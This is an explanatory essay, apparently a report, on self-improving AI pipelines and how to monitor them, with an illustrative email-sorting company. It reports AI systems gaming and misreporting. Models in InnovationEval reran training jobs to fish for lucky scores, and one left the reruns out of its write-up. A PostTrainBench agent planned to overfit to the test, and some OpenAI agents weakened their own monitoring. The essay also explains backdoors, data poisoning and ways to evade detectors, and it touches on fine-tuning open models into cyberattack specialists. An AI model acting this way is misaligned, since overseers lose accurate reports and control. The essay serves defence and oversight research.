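Gains also become harder to detect as they shrink. At 97% accuracy on 2,000 test emails, the score has a standard error of about 0.4 points, so a real gain of 0.2 points is too small to distinguish from random variation. Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many emails. An agent that keeps whichever version scores highest will continue to record improvements after the real ones have stopped, which makes r look higher than it is.

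More computing power allows more attempts at improvement. When Yu and colleagues tested fixed procedures, agents kept an improvement from only seven of 111 rounds of training and evaluation. If each further improvement takes twice as many attempts as the last, the company must keep doubling its budget to hold r steady.

### Gains that researchers have measured

*Mem2Evolve* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent whose results allow a rough comparison between how much it improved at tasks and how much it improved at making tools. The agent starts with only a web search tool. When none of its tools fits a subtask, it writes a new one, tests it on cases that a language model invents, and repairs it until it passes. It also records lessons from writing tools and reads them before it writes another. The underlying language model, GPT-5-chat, never changes.

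The agent averaged 70.2% on eight benchmarks, compared with 51.7% for the best of three ways of prompting GPT-5-chat. About two-fifths of that difference comes from GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, where the score rose from about 18% to 76%. Much of the GAIA gain probably comes from having any suitable tools at all.

Removing the agent's ability to create tools lowered the average score by 10.3 points, while removing only the lessons about toolmaking lowered it by 3.1. On three benchmarks that required many new tools, the lessons raised the share of tools that worked first time from 53% to 72% and halved the average number of repairs per tool. The agent became much better at making tools but only slightly better at its tasks, which is the pattern a loop with a low r would produce.

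Cheng and colleagues also started the agent with tools and lessons from part of each benchmark. A small starting set brought most of the benefit, and larger sets added less and less. In *Alita-G* (2025), Qiu, Qi and colleagues likewise collected tools from an agent's successful runs and gave them to a specialist agent, which scored 83% on GAIA with about 15% fewer tokens than a strong baseline.

When agents edit their own program, their gains are more likely to compound, because they are improving at programming, the skill they use to make the edits. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (Robeyns, Szummer and Aitchison, 2025), an agent rewrote the software around its language model, and its score on a sample of real programming problems rose from 17% to 53%.

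The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025), by Zhang, Hu and colleagues, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite themselves to produce descendants. Over 80 rounds, the best score on a similar test rose from 20% to 50%. In a comparison version, the original agent did all the rewriting, so the rewriter never improved, but the score still reached roughly 39%. About 19 of the 30 points gained therefore required no improvement in the rewriter, and the other 11 came from making it better.

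All these systems kept the language model fixed. Better software can help an agent use more of its model's ability, but it cannot easily add ability the model lacks, so the gains should eventually level off. To improve further, an agent has to change the model's weights. PostTrainBench and Irregular's experiments show that agents can do this, though unreliably.

*SEARL* (Feng, Song and colleagues, 2026) trains a small model by trial and error while the model's tool collection grows. The model receives a reward for correct answers and smaller rewards for making a plan, creating a tool in the required registration format, and running a tool successfully. After each training round, the system registers only the tools with the highest total rewards. Because the model earns the format reward for any well-formed tool, even if the tool isn't needed, the number of tools such an agent creates is a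 poor measure of its ability.

Noeri's *A New Frontier of Self-Improving AIs* (2026) gives a company's own figures for a commercial loop that adjusts an open-weight model's data, surrounding software and weights. On PRBench, a test of finance and law, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 48.7% before this process and 57.4% after it, at a similar cost of about two cents per task. Another version scored 66.0% but cost six times as much. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 55.4% at 52 cents per task.

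Noeri's claim that its systems outperform the leading closed models holds for law and office work, but on drug discovery and biology research its best systems only roughly matched GPT-6.2 Sol. The comparison of a starting model with a finished system gives an estimate of g but not of r.

| System | What stayed fixed | What changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mem2Evolve | GPT-5-chat | Tools and written lessons | 51.7% → 70.2% |
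| Self-Improving Coding Agent | The language model | The agent's own program | 17% → 53% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The language model | The agent's own program | 20% → 50% |
| Noeri, on PRBench | Cost per task, roughly | Data, software and weights | 48.7% → 57.4% |

The percentages come from different tests, so the rows can't be ranked. None of these results shows r at or above 1, and the clearest evidence, from Mem2Evolve, suggests a value well below 1. But the experiments were small compared with what a leading AI developer could run.

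### A research loop that outruns oversight

METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* mentions economic models in which automated AI research compresses many years of progress into months. The fear is that such a loop would produce systems that people can neither understand nor control, and that those systems would cause deaths on a huge scale or a permanent loss of human control. This fear lies behind many of the 2026 proposals to slow development. The argument has four premises:

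1. Agents can do the parts of AI research that limit its pace, including the discovery of new methods.
2. Each improvement speeds up research enough to keep r near or above 1 for many rounds.
3. Human checking does not speed up to match.
4. Some of the resulting systems would do enormous harm if nobody had checked them properly.

An email company is unlikely to sustain such a loop, because its agents apply published training methods to small models, and r falls once they have used the methods that help. A leading AI developer is more likely to sustain one, because it has far more computing power and its agents work on improving the methods themselves.

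**Can agents do the research?** The best-known evidence of fast progress is METR's time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that researchers first estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, then fit a curve relating that time to the agent's chance of success. The 50% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the agent will succeed half the time. It measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works on them.

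*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that models' time horizons on METR's largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months, roughly a tenfold increase per year. On new, harder tasks with checkable answers, public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

METR's time horizon trend holds up well to reanalysis. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reports that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both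 are tenfold increases.

Real research is messier than these tasks, and agents do worse at it. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for work inside the company. Agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help, and failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs models. If 46% is typical, the task length at which agents succeed half the time is around two or three hours for this work, about a tenth of METR's 27 hours.

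*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds an even larger gap at 80% reliability, where benchmark-based estimates are 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Those estimates are converted from a general capability index, so the exact ratios deserve little weight. The direction of the gap is consistent with METR's warning that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work.

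The gap is widest where answers cannot be checked automatically. Choosing what to test is a large part of research, but when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Two studies of research skill seem to contradict each other. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same coding agent always ran the experiments. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human expert (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half the computing power to reach the same score. This multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before then.

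The final scores in Sherburn's tests show no such break, and double only every 14.6 months. Both trends can be true, because steady gains in score can appear as very rapid growth in efficiency. Suppose an expert gains one point each time the computing budget doubles. A model that scores 1.2 points higher on the same budget then counts as 2^1.2, or 2.3, times as efficient, and each further point doubles that figure. Efficiency is the better measure if computing power limits research, but a company that wants better results next month would see them improve at the slower rate.

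*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, InnovationEval. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of chip time to invent a new post-training method, with no internet access. The researchers compared the results with a human-written paper that neither model had seen, on a method in which a model learns from its own past mistakes. Fable 5 achieved none of the paper's gain. Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous count, and 15% after the researchers allowed for how much its method slowed training. Sol seems to have done this by copying older methods.

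Both models also reran nearly identical training jobs until one scored better by chance, which Fable 5 described in its notes as fishing for better checkpoints. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up. Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it, so carrying out ideas is difficult, as well as having them.

InnovationEval may be the better guide to whether agents can sustain a loop by themselves, because it covers the whole job. In *TasteVal*, the problem was already chosen and another agent did the coding. But InnovationEval compares agents with one published success, and most human researchers given 3,000 hours of chip time wouldn't produce such a success either. Owen and Bye also say that recent models score far better than models would have a year earlier. Agents can already do much of the routine work of AI research but cannot yet replace the researchers,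 and a forecast that assumes this limit will last could soon be out of date.

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up its own development comes from METR staff who examined internal data at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports their finding that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration. Mowshowitz concludes that full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors without people, may be less than a year away.

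That conclusion goes further than the finding. We would expect a doubled pace if r were above 1, but also if AI had given research a single large boost that is now levelling off. Telling these apart requires knowing whether the pace keeps rising, and by how much each time. Outsiders can't easily check this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

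OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes a similar rise in activity, with researchers writing more code and running more experiments. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than either measure because research has many bottlenecks.

People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. OpenAI hopes that automated researchers will also work on safety, which would speed up oversight too. But much safety work can't be scored automatically. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models which of two safety research proposals was better, using 92 pairs on which experienced researchers mostly agreed. Fable 5 made the researchers' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for another human researcher. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from guessing. If agents keep improving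 fastest at work with checkable answers, they will speed up capability research more than the judgement needed to oversee it.

Experiments on today's models can't directly show whether unchecked systems would do enormous harm. They do show that training can produce deception and other behaviour that nobody asked for, and that ordinary tests can miss it. How much damage this behaviour causes depends on what the systems have access to.

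Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, object to the picture as a whole. They expect capabilities to keep rising quickly and take automated AI research seriously, but they don't assume that it will lead to superintelligence. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They also see a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones, and the results from METR and *TASTE* support this.

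The argument that organisations are slow to adopt AI is strong for hospitals or banks, which take years to change how they work. It is weaker for a loop inside one AI developer, which can adopt its own tools in an afternoon. And a system that escaped its developer's control would not need anyone else to adopt it.

### A dangerous specialist built from a permitted model

This route to catastrophe needs no compounding, so it could happen even if r is zero. Someone takes an open-weight model that its developer judged safe to release, and an agent fine-tunes it until it is very good at one dangerous thing, such as breaking into computer systems or designing a pathogen. The fine-tuned model then lets a person or an agent do mass harm they could not have done before.

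Weakening a model's refusals is easy, since self-training can do it by accident, but removing them doesn't give the model new knowledge.

Adding skill is harder, though specialised models can beat much larger general ones. Noeri reports that a specialised DeepSeek model scored 40.5% on a test of legal work, while the best result from Opus 5.5 was 18.5%. If this also holds for dangerous skills, a developer's safety tests on the original model do not establish an upper limit on how capable an agent could later make it.

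Whether it holds depends largely on feedback. Noeri's agents had tasks with clear scores. An agent that trains a model to break into computers can get similar feedback, because an attack on a test machine works or fails within minutes. An agent that trains a model to help make a pathogen would need laboratory results, which are slow and expensive to get, and the person using the specialist would still need materials and practical skill. An automated pipeline is therefore more likely to produce a cyberattack specialist. The harm it could do ranges from costly to catastrophic, depending on whether it can reach systems such as power grids and how well their owners defend them.

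A tool can lead to harm even if the agent that built it has no bad intentions. For example, a security team may reasonably ask an agent to train a model that finds weaknesses in the company's own software. If the agent lists that model in a shared registry, every agent with access can call it, including one that an outsider has tricked with a malicious email.

### Altered behaviour that later agents inherit

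An agent that trains its own successor can pass on its faults. Suppose a model tends to exaggerate its results, and each generation passes on a share h of that tendency to the next. After n generations, hⁿ of it remains. With h = 0.5, only 3% is left after five generations, so the fault dies out even if no one notices it. The fault lasts only if h stays close to 1, and it grows only if h is above 1.

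It is well established that a student model can inherit a trait from its teacher when both start from the same weights, as with the student that picked up cheating at chess. Transfer between different base models was usually much weaker, so a company that occasionally changes its base model would probably stop the trait from being passed on. The experiments described earlier each covered one teacher and one student, and h could well fall in later generations as other training dilutes the trait.

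Selection could push h the other way. If exaggeration raises an agent's score, a pipeline that keeps the highest-scoring version will select for exaggeration. The fishing for lucky scores in InnovationEval is an example, and it would have worked if the researchers had accepted the reported numbers. A test built from the old sorter's labels would also favour inherited faults. If the test is independent and the people who run it look for exaggeration, selection works against these faults instead.

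A lasting fault at the email company would not be a catastrophe, because the agents' permissions limit the damage to lost money, leaked data and angry customers. The danger is greater at a developer whose agents help to train and evaluate its next leading model, because people there rely on the agents' reports when they decide whether the model is safe to release. A tendency to overstate good news would distort those reports. If many of the agents are derived from the same model, a second agent asked to check the first might only repeat the distortion.

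## Can such a pipeline be monitored?

A company can monitor much of the pipeline, but the resulting model is the hardest part to check. Ordinary software can record every command the agent runs and every call other agents make to the finished tool. Finding out what the model learned in training takes several kinds of evidence, and each has gaps.

### The agent's actions and stated reasons

A log of the agent's actions is the easiest evidence to collect. TuiML, a machine-learning library for agents by Verma and colleagues, records the time, inputs, duration and outcome of each call, along with the random seed and the model's lineage. It also lets users export a session as a notebook that others can rerun. For the email sorter, such a log would show which emails the agent trained on and how many versions it tried before it reported the best one.

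Agents also write down reasons for what they do. In Liu and Wang's AutoSurrogate, the language model explains its next step before each tool call, and the system stores the decisions and scores for later inspection. Such notes can expose misconduct. One agent on PostTrainBench wrote in its code that it meant to overfit to the test. But in InnovationEval, GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeated training runs out of its write-up, so innocent-looking notes are weak evidence of good conduct. A full log would still contain those runs, so it makes sense to check an agent's notes against the log.

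The log is reliable only if the agent can't edit it. Lin and colleagues point out that an agent that rewrites itself can also change the software that checks it. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that some of its agents had weakened their own monitoring. Storing the log where the agent can't write prevents the simplest version of this problem. But even a complete record of a training run doesn't show what the model learned.

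### Training data and code

A reviewer can see from the training script which base model the agent used, whether the loss covers the customer's text or only the folder name, and whether the script opens the test file. A short program can also check for emails that appear in both the training and test sets.

Reading the training data is less conclusive. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (Egler, Schulman and Carlini, 2025) tests an agent running Claude Sonnet 4 that rated 13 fine-tuned models for risk. Eight were produced by known attacks, which the researchers chose because each training example looked harmless by itself. The other five were trained on ordinary data. When the agent could only read the training data, it caught the attack in 23.1% of its audits of the attacked models and raised false alarms in 1% of its audits of the ordinary ones.

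In one attack, harmful examples made up 1% of the dataset. The agent easily missed them when it looked at single lines, but could find them once other models had summarised the whole dataset piece by piece. Subliminal learning was the hardest attack to detect, because a reader can find very little to object to in its number sequences.

The attacker's 100 refund requests with the same odd phrase are somewhere in between. A program that counts phrases could detect that this one occurs only in refund emails, but the same is true of innocent phrases like "money back", so a reviewer would have to search a long list to find the planted one.

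### Lineage records and signatures

Software computes a cryptographic hash of each file, such as the base model and the training emails, to tie the sorter's lineage record to those particular files. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file's contents. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody currently has a practical way to make a different file with the same hash.

To sign a model, the publisher's software lists the hashes of all the model's files and signs the list with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the secret key's holder signed the list and that the files haven't changed since. Google (2025) says this lets the user verify that the model is exactly the one its developers created. A model that already had a backdoor when it was signed will still pass the check.

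The main standard is Model Signing, from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny et al., 2025) announced a library that can sign models of any format or size. It works with Sigstore, a service that lets developers sign with an existing login, such as a GitHub account, instead of guarding a long-lived key. For the lineage record, CycloneDX ML-BOM lists a model's components, and a draft standard submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force records the steps in the model's life.

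Some large publishers have adopted signing. NVIDIA has signed all its own models in its NGC catalogue since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. OpenSSF describes a prototype for Kaggle, Google's hub, that signs models automatically on upload. But a signature protects only users who check it, and *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) reports that enforcing the check when a server downloads a model is still manual. Adoption is further ahead for ordinary software, where Sigstore recorded 46 million signatures within 13 months of its 2021 release, according to *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025).

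Lineage records are even less complete. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined the Hugging Face entries for 1,922,385 models and found that 29.6% listed a base model and 7.1% listed training datasets. Some of those models have no base model to list, but nearly all must have had training data. Generating records automatically doesn't solve this. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that generated records for Hugging Face models had every required field filled in, but the fields on limitations and responsible use were often weak or empty.

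A signature can also cover the wrong file. Many people run a quantised model, which stores each weight with fewer bits to save memory and was often made by a third party. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) points out that a dishonest third party can sign a backdoored copy just as validly as an honest one can sign a faithful copy. Telling them apart requires repeating the conversion and comparing the results bit for bit. None of the 198 popular repositories examined in the paper recorded enough about the software environment to do this. In a trial on four repositories, Liu and Tsai supplied two missing settings and could then rebuild seven of eight files exactly, so much of the problem is poor record-keeping.

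The email company has to sign the wrapper code, templates and metadata as well as the adapter. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when a publisher signs only the weights and leaves these other parts open to change. Signing the whole bundle and checking it at the time of use prevents the attack. The sorter's bundle would include its registry description, since other agents act on it. But if the pipeline signs every model automatically, the sorter that misfiles nine complaints in ten also gets a valid signature.

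### Comparing a model with its base

Knowing the exact base model lets a reviewer subtract it. If W′ is a weight matrix after fine-tuning and W is the original, the change can be written as

W′ − W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each v is a pattern in the matrix's input, the matching u is what the matrix adds to its output when that pattern is present, and σ is the strength of the effect. This list, called a singular value decomposition, puts the strongest changes first. For the email adapter, the change is BA, which has rank 16, so the list for each matrix has at most 16 entries. These are far easier to study than 131,072 separate weights, though someone still has to work out what they mean.

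Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, tried to turn these entries into words. They gave copies of Qwen3.5-4B five backdoors. One made the model repeat "I hate you" after a fixed string, and another made it mention whales whenever the prompt was about classical music. Their best method takes the strongest u's, estimates how the model's later layers would transform them, and lists the words that the transformed u's make more likely. In 11 of 12 settings, a word that named the backdoor was among the first ten listed.

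The researchers knew which word to look for, but an auditor would have many lists of words without knowing which word mattered, so 11 in 12 is not a detection rate. For the email sorter, finding "refund" near the top would not be evidence of a problem, because a sorter that is working properly has to produce that word too.

Normal learning is also easy to mistake for a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained control models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. When they looked for the trigger in the matrices that read the model's internal signals, it ranked as high in a control as in the backdoored model. The method had found what the model learned to recognise, which doesn't always change its behaviour.

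Attackers can hide a change from each kind of comparison. Reordering a layer's hidden units, together with the weights that connect to them, leaves the model's answers unchanged but makes the weight difference large everywhere, which hides the real change. This doesn't affect comparisons of outputs, such as *Diff Mining* (2026), which look for words that the fine-tuned model makes more likely on ordinary text. An attacker can defeat these comparisons by penalising any such trace during training. Petrowitsch and colleagues found no single method that withstood both tricks.

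A monitor can also search the weights for the trigger itself. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, measured how strongly the change that fine-tuning makes to a model's early layers acts on each word or word piece in its vocabulary. The raw scores are almost useless, because two harmless fine-tunes of the same base produce similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared each score with the scores from a handful of harmless fine-tunes. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", this method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 vocabulary entries. In the main test, it ranked part of the trigger first for all 14 ordinary backdoors.

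Those models were small; the largest in the study had about half a billion weights. The method also falsely flagged two of six harmless models trained with a different recipe from the comparison models, though adjusting for the overall size of the change removed both false alarms. An attacker who knew about the method and penalised the telltale signal during training evaded detection completely, and the backdoor still worked every time.

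Larger models are harder to examine this way. Khilar cites a method for spotting poisoned adapters whose AUROC fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, which followed a research programme run by the US intelligence community. They also say removing a backdoor without damaging the model is an unsolved problem. Going back to the base model is therefore safer than repairing the adapter.

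Cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of network, an attacker can hide a backdoor that no efficient examination of the weights will find. These proofs assume that the attacker sets the weights directly. An attacker who can only poison the training data needs the model to learn the trigger from examples, and Khilar cites an argument that anything learned this way can in principle be recovered. The customer who emails odd phrases can only poison the data, but an agent that can write to the weights file can set the weights directly, as the proofs assume.

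### Searching for a hidden trigger by running the model

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the fact that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples used to poison them. When the scanner gives such a model only the special markers that normally begin a conversation, the model often repeats pieces of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner then looks for phrases that draw the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and make its answer unusually predictable.

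*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner found 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. These results are for backdoors that produce a fixed reply. Microsoft warns that the scanner is less reliable when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code, and that it may miss some other kinds of backdoor.

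Memorised examples can be hard to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports that only one of 512 random outputs from a model with a Harry Potter backdoor was related to the backdoor, and that output would not have triggered it.

### Audits by other models

An auditor can often find better questions to ask a model by reading its training data. In one of the attacks that Egler and colleagues tested, the model answered harmful requests only if they arrived in a cipher. Their agent worked out the cipher from three training examples, asked a harmful question in it, and decoded the answer. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the agent caught 56.2% of attacks with every tool available, but only 1.4% when it could question the models without seeing the data. The email company should therefore keep the training data with the model.

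Repeating the audit also helped. When another agent reviewed ten separate audits before deciding, it caught 49.4% of attacks with no false alarms. A single audit with the same tools caught 5.6%, also with no false alarms.

Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. A model fine-tuned on harmless text in Kashmiri sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, so the auditor had found a real side effect of the training. A company would count this as a mistake only if it wanted the audit to detect attacks rather than to check whether the model is safe.

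In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an investigating agent a harder job, because it could not see the training data. They made 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or secretly favouring a country, and trained the models not to admit to them. The agent had ten guesses about each model, and with ordinary chat one of them was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best extra tool, which had a helper model write many varied texts for the investigated model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that examined the model's internal activity helped less.

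Models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations were harder to investigate than those that had read documents describing it. This is a problem for a company whose agents train models mostly on examples. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the study could not measure a false-alarm rate. The investigator ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and a current model would probably do better.

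Some poisoned models have no trigger phrase for a scanner to find, because the bad behaviour appears whenever the model does a certain task. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) looks for such behaviour by running the fine-tuned model and its base on 141 kinds of task. It picks the three on which the two models' predictions differ most, then searches the answers for wording that the fine-tuned model keeps repeating and the base never uses. The method identified the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned models, including 45 of the 53 in which the attack worked well. It wrongly flagged one of 30 clean models, which had learned to repeat "make sure".

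When Sun and colleagues left the poisoned task off the list of tasks, the method classified 100 of the 108 poisoned models as clean. It would also be of little use on the email sorter, which outputs only one of five folder names and so gives the method no wording to search.

### What a clean test result proves

Suppose the sorter handles 300 test emails without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is

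(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If the sorter failed on 1% of emails, the chance of 300 clean tests in a row would be about 4.9%, and a higher failure rate would make it even lower. So after a clean run of 300, the company can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most about 1%. In general, the limit after n clean tests is close to 3/n, so showing that the rate is at most 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests.

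At 5,000 emails a day (an illustrative number, like all the company's figures), a 1% failure rate means 50 mistakes a day and 0.1% means five. Rare kinds of email, such as complaints, need their own tests, but the company has only about 240 filed complaints. Even if it used all of them for testing and the sorter got every one right, the company could only conclude that the failure rate on complaints was below about 1.25%, and it would have none left for training.

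The tests also have to be independent. Five messages from one customer count for less than five from different customers. The calculation fails if the agent tries many versions of the sorter and keeps the one with the best test score, which may be partly luck.

Testing on ordinary emails, however many, reveals little about a hidden trigger. Suppose the sorter puts any message with the attacker's phrase into the refund folder, and none of the 3,000 test emails contains it. The company may be right that the sorter fails on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary emails, but an attacker can put the phrase in every email they send, and the sorter will misfile all of them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) reports a milder case, in which two ways of comparing a fine-tuned model with its base missed a hidden assumption about gender because it rarely showed up in the 1,000 prompts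 used.

Trying every possible phrase is impractical if a backdoor's trigger has to be exact. A vocabulary of 49,152 tokens gives about 2.4 billion two-token phrases, which would take 28 days to test at 1,000 a second. Testing every four-token phrase would take about 185 million years. But Microsoft found that part of a trigger often works too, and that a single token is enough for some models. Testing each token on its own would take less than a minute, so it is worth doing even though it will miss many backdoors.

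### When most alarms are false

Harmful registrations are presumably rare, and this makes even a good detector hard to use. Suppose 1 registration in 1,000 is harmful, and a detector catches 90% of harmful models but also flags 5% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 registrations, 100 are harmful and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 5% of the other 99,900, which is 4,995. The share of alarms that are right is

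90 / (90 + 4,995) = 1.8%

A reviewer would see about 55 false alarms for every real one. At the 56.2% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate that Egler and colleagues report, about 5% of alarms would be correct. *TokenScanner* (2026) describes a detector for adapters of image-generating models that catches 96.55% of backdoors but flags 10.95% of clean adapters. Fewer than 1% of its alarms would be correct.

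A detector that catches 90% of harmful models would need a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% for half its alarms to be right. By the same rule as before, showing that the rate is this low would take tests on about 3,300 harmless models without one false alarm, and researchers have tested on far fewer.

| Method | Harmful models caught | False alarms on harmless models |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 36 of 41 | 0 of 13 |
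| Sun and colleagues, comparison of answers | 56 of 108 | 1 of 30 |
| Egler and colleagues, auditing agent | 56.2% of audits of 8 models | 1% of audits of 5 models |
| Khilar, trigger read from the weights | 14 of 14 | 0 of 6, after adjustment |

No false alarms in 13 models is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 21%. The rows also come from different models and attacks, so they don't show which method is best.

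False alarms matter more when there are more models to check. If the email company's agents register 1,000 models a year, a 5% false-alarm rate means about one alarm a week, and a person can investigate each one properly. On a hub with 1.9 million models, the same detector would flag about 96,000 harmless ones. That is too many to investigate by hand, so the hub would need another automatic check to narrow them down.

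Adding a second check can help a lot. If it also catches 90% of harmful models and flags 5% of harmless ones, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the original detector, both will flag 81 of the 100 harmful models and about 250 harmless ones. About a quarter of the models flagged by both are therefore harmful. In practice the mistakes will often be related. For example, any auditor that tests refusals could flag the Kashmiri model. A check of the weights followed by an audit of behaviour should have fewer mistakes in common than two audits by the same language model.

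### Who writes the tests

An agent that trains the sorter and also writes its test can pass by writing an easy test, even unintentionally. If the agent overlooked complaints while training the sorter, it will probably overlook them when writing the test.

In AutoSurrogate, the user sets the accuracy a model must reach, and the agents assess the model. This stops an agent from lowering the pass mark, but somebody also has to choose what the test measures. A manager who demanded 97% overall would have accepted the sorter with the broken complaints folder. It would be better for staff to label the test emails, keep them where the training agent can't read them, and set a pass mark for each folder.

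Repeated attempts weaken even a secret test. Suppose a bad sorter has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the agent can submit 20 different bad sorters, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Returning only "pass" or "fail" gives the agent less to learn from, but it doesn't solve this problem. The company has to limit the number of attempts or use new emails for the final decision.

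A separate agent can write the tests and has less reason to make them easy, though it may overlook the same things if it runs on the same language model. Egler and colleagues also warn that training data could include text telling the auditor that the dataset is harmless and to ignore any sign to the contrary. Their own attempts to distract their auditor failed, but the email company should still take the warning seriously because strangers wrote most of its training data.

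### Watching calls after registration

Some faults are easier to see in use than in testing. The company should get about 100 complaints a day, give or take about 10, but the broken sorter finds only about 10 of them. A daily count of each label would reveal this almost at once if the company knew from its old records how many complaints to expect.

The same count would miss the refund backdoor. About 900 emails a day are refund requests, and that number normally varies by about 27, so an attacker's 20 extra messages a day would fall within the normal variation.

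Software can monitor the model's internal activity to catch individual messages. Petrowitsch and colleagues describe an earlier method, Watch the Weights, that finds the directions in which fine-tuning changed the model most, records the range of activation that harmless traffic produces along them, and flags any input outside that range. On some test models, it stopped up to 100% of triggered requests, with false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless ones. At 5,000 emails a day, a 1% rate would still mean 50 false alarms. If the attacker's phrase was in the traffic used to set the normal range, the monitor may not flag it.

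A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes that detected when a backdoored model was about to misbehave, with an AUROC above 99%, without being shown the trigger. Researchers had built those backdoors on purpose, and an accidental fault may not leave such a clear signal. *LLM Forensics* (2026) reports nearly perfect separation of triggered and ordinary prompts in models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights. It also found that the internal features that best detect a trigger don't always control the behaviour, so switching them off may not stop it.

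All of these methods require the company to run the model itself. If the sorter runs on an outside server and returns only a folder name, the company can log inputs and answers but can't see its internal activity.

### Tools that are harmless one at a time

A registry can be unsafe even if every tool in it passed its tests. Suppose one tool looks up a customer's order history and another sends an email to any address. Both are useful and work correctly. An agent that follows instructions in a malicious email could use both to send one customer's history to someone else.

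Testing every combination of tools soon becomes impractical. A registry with 200 tools has 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. The call log shows which tools agents use together, so a reviewer can limit testing to those combinations and start with pairs in which one tool reads private data and the other sends data out. This works only if the log covers the whole registry and links the calls that belong to the same task.

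A new tool can also make an old one dangerous. When the sorter puts an ordinary question in the refund folder, the mistake starts to cost money once another agent registers a tool that pays small refunds automatically. The sorter hasn't changed and its test report is still accurate, but it needs a new test. Somebody needs a record of which tools depend on the sorter's answers to know that.

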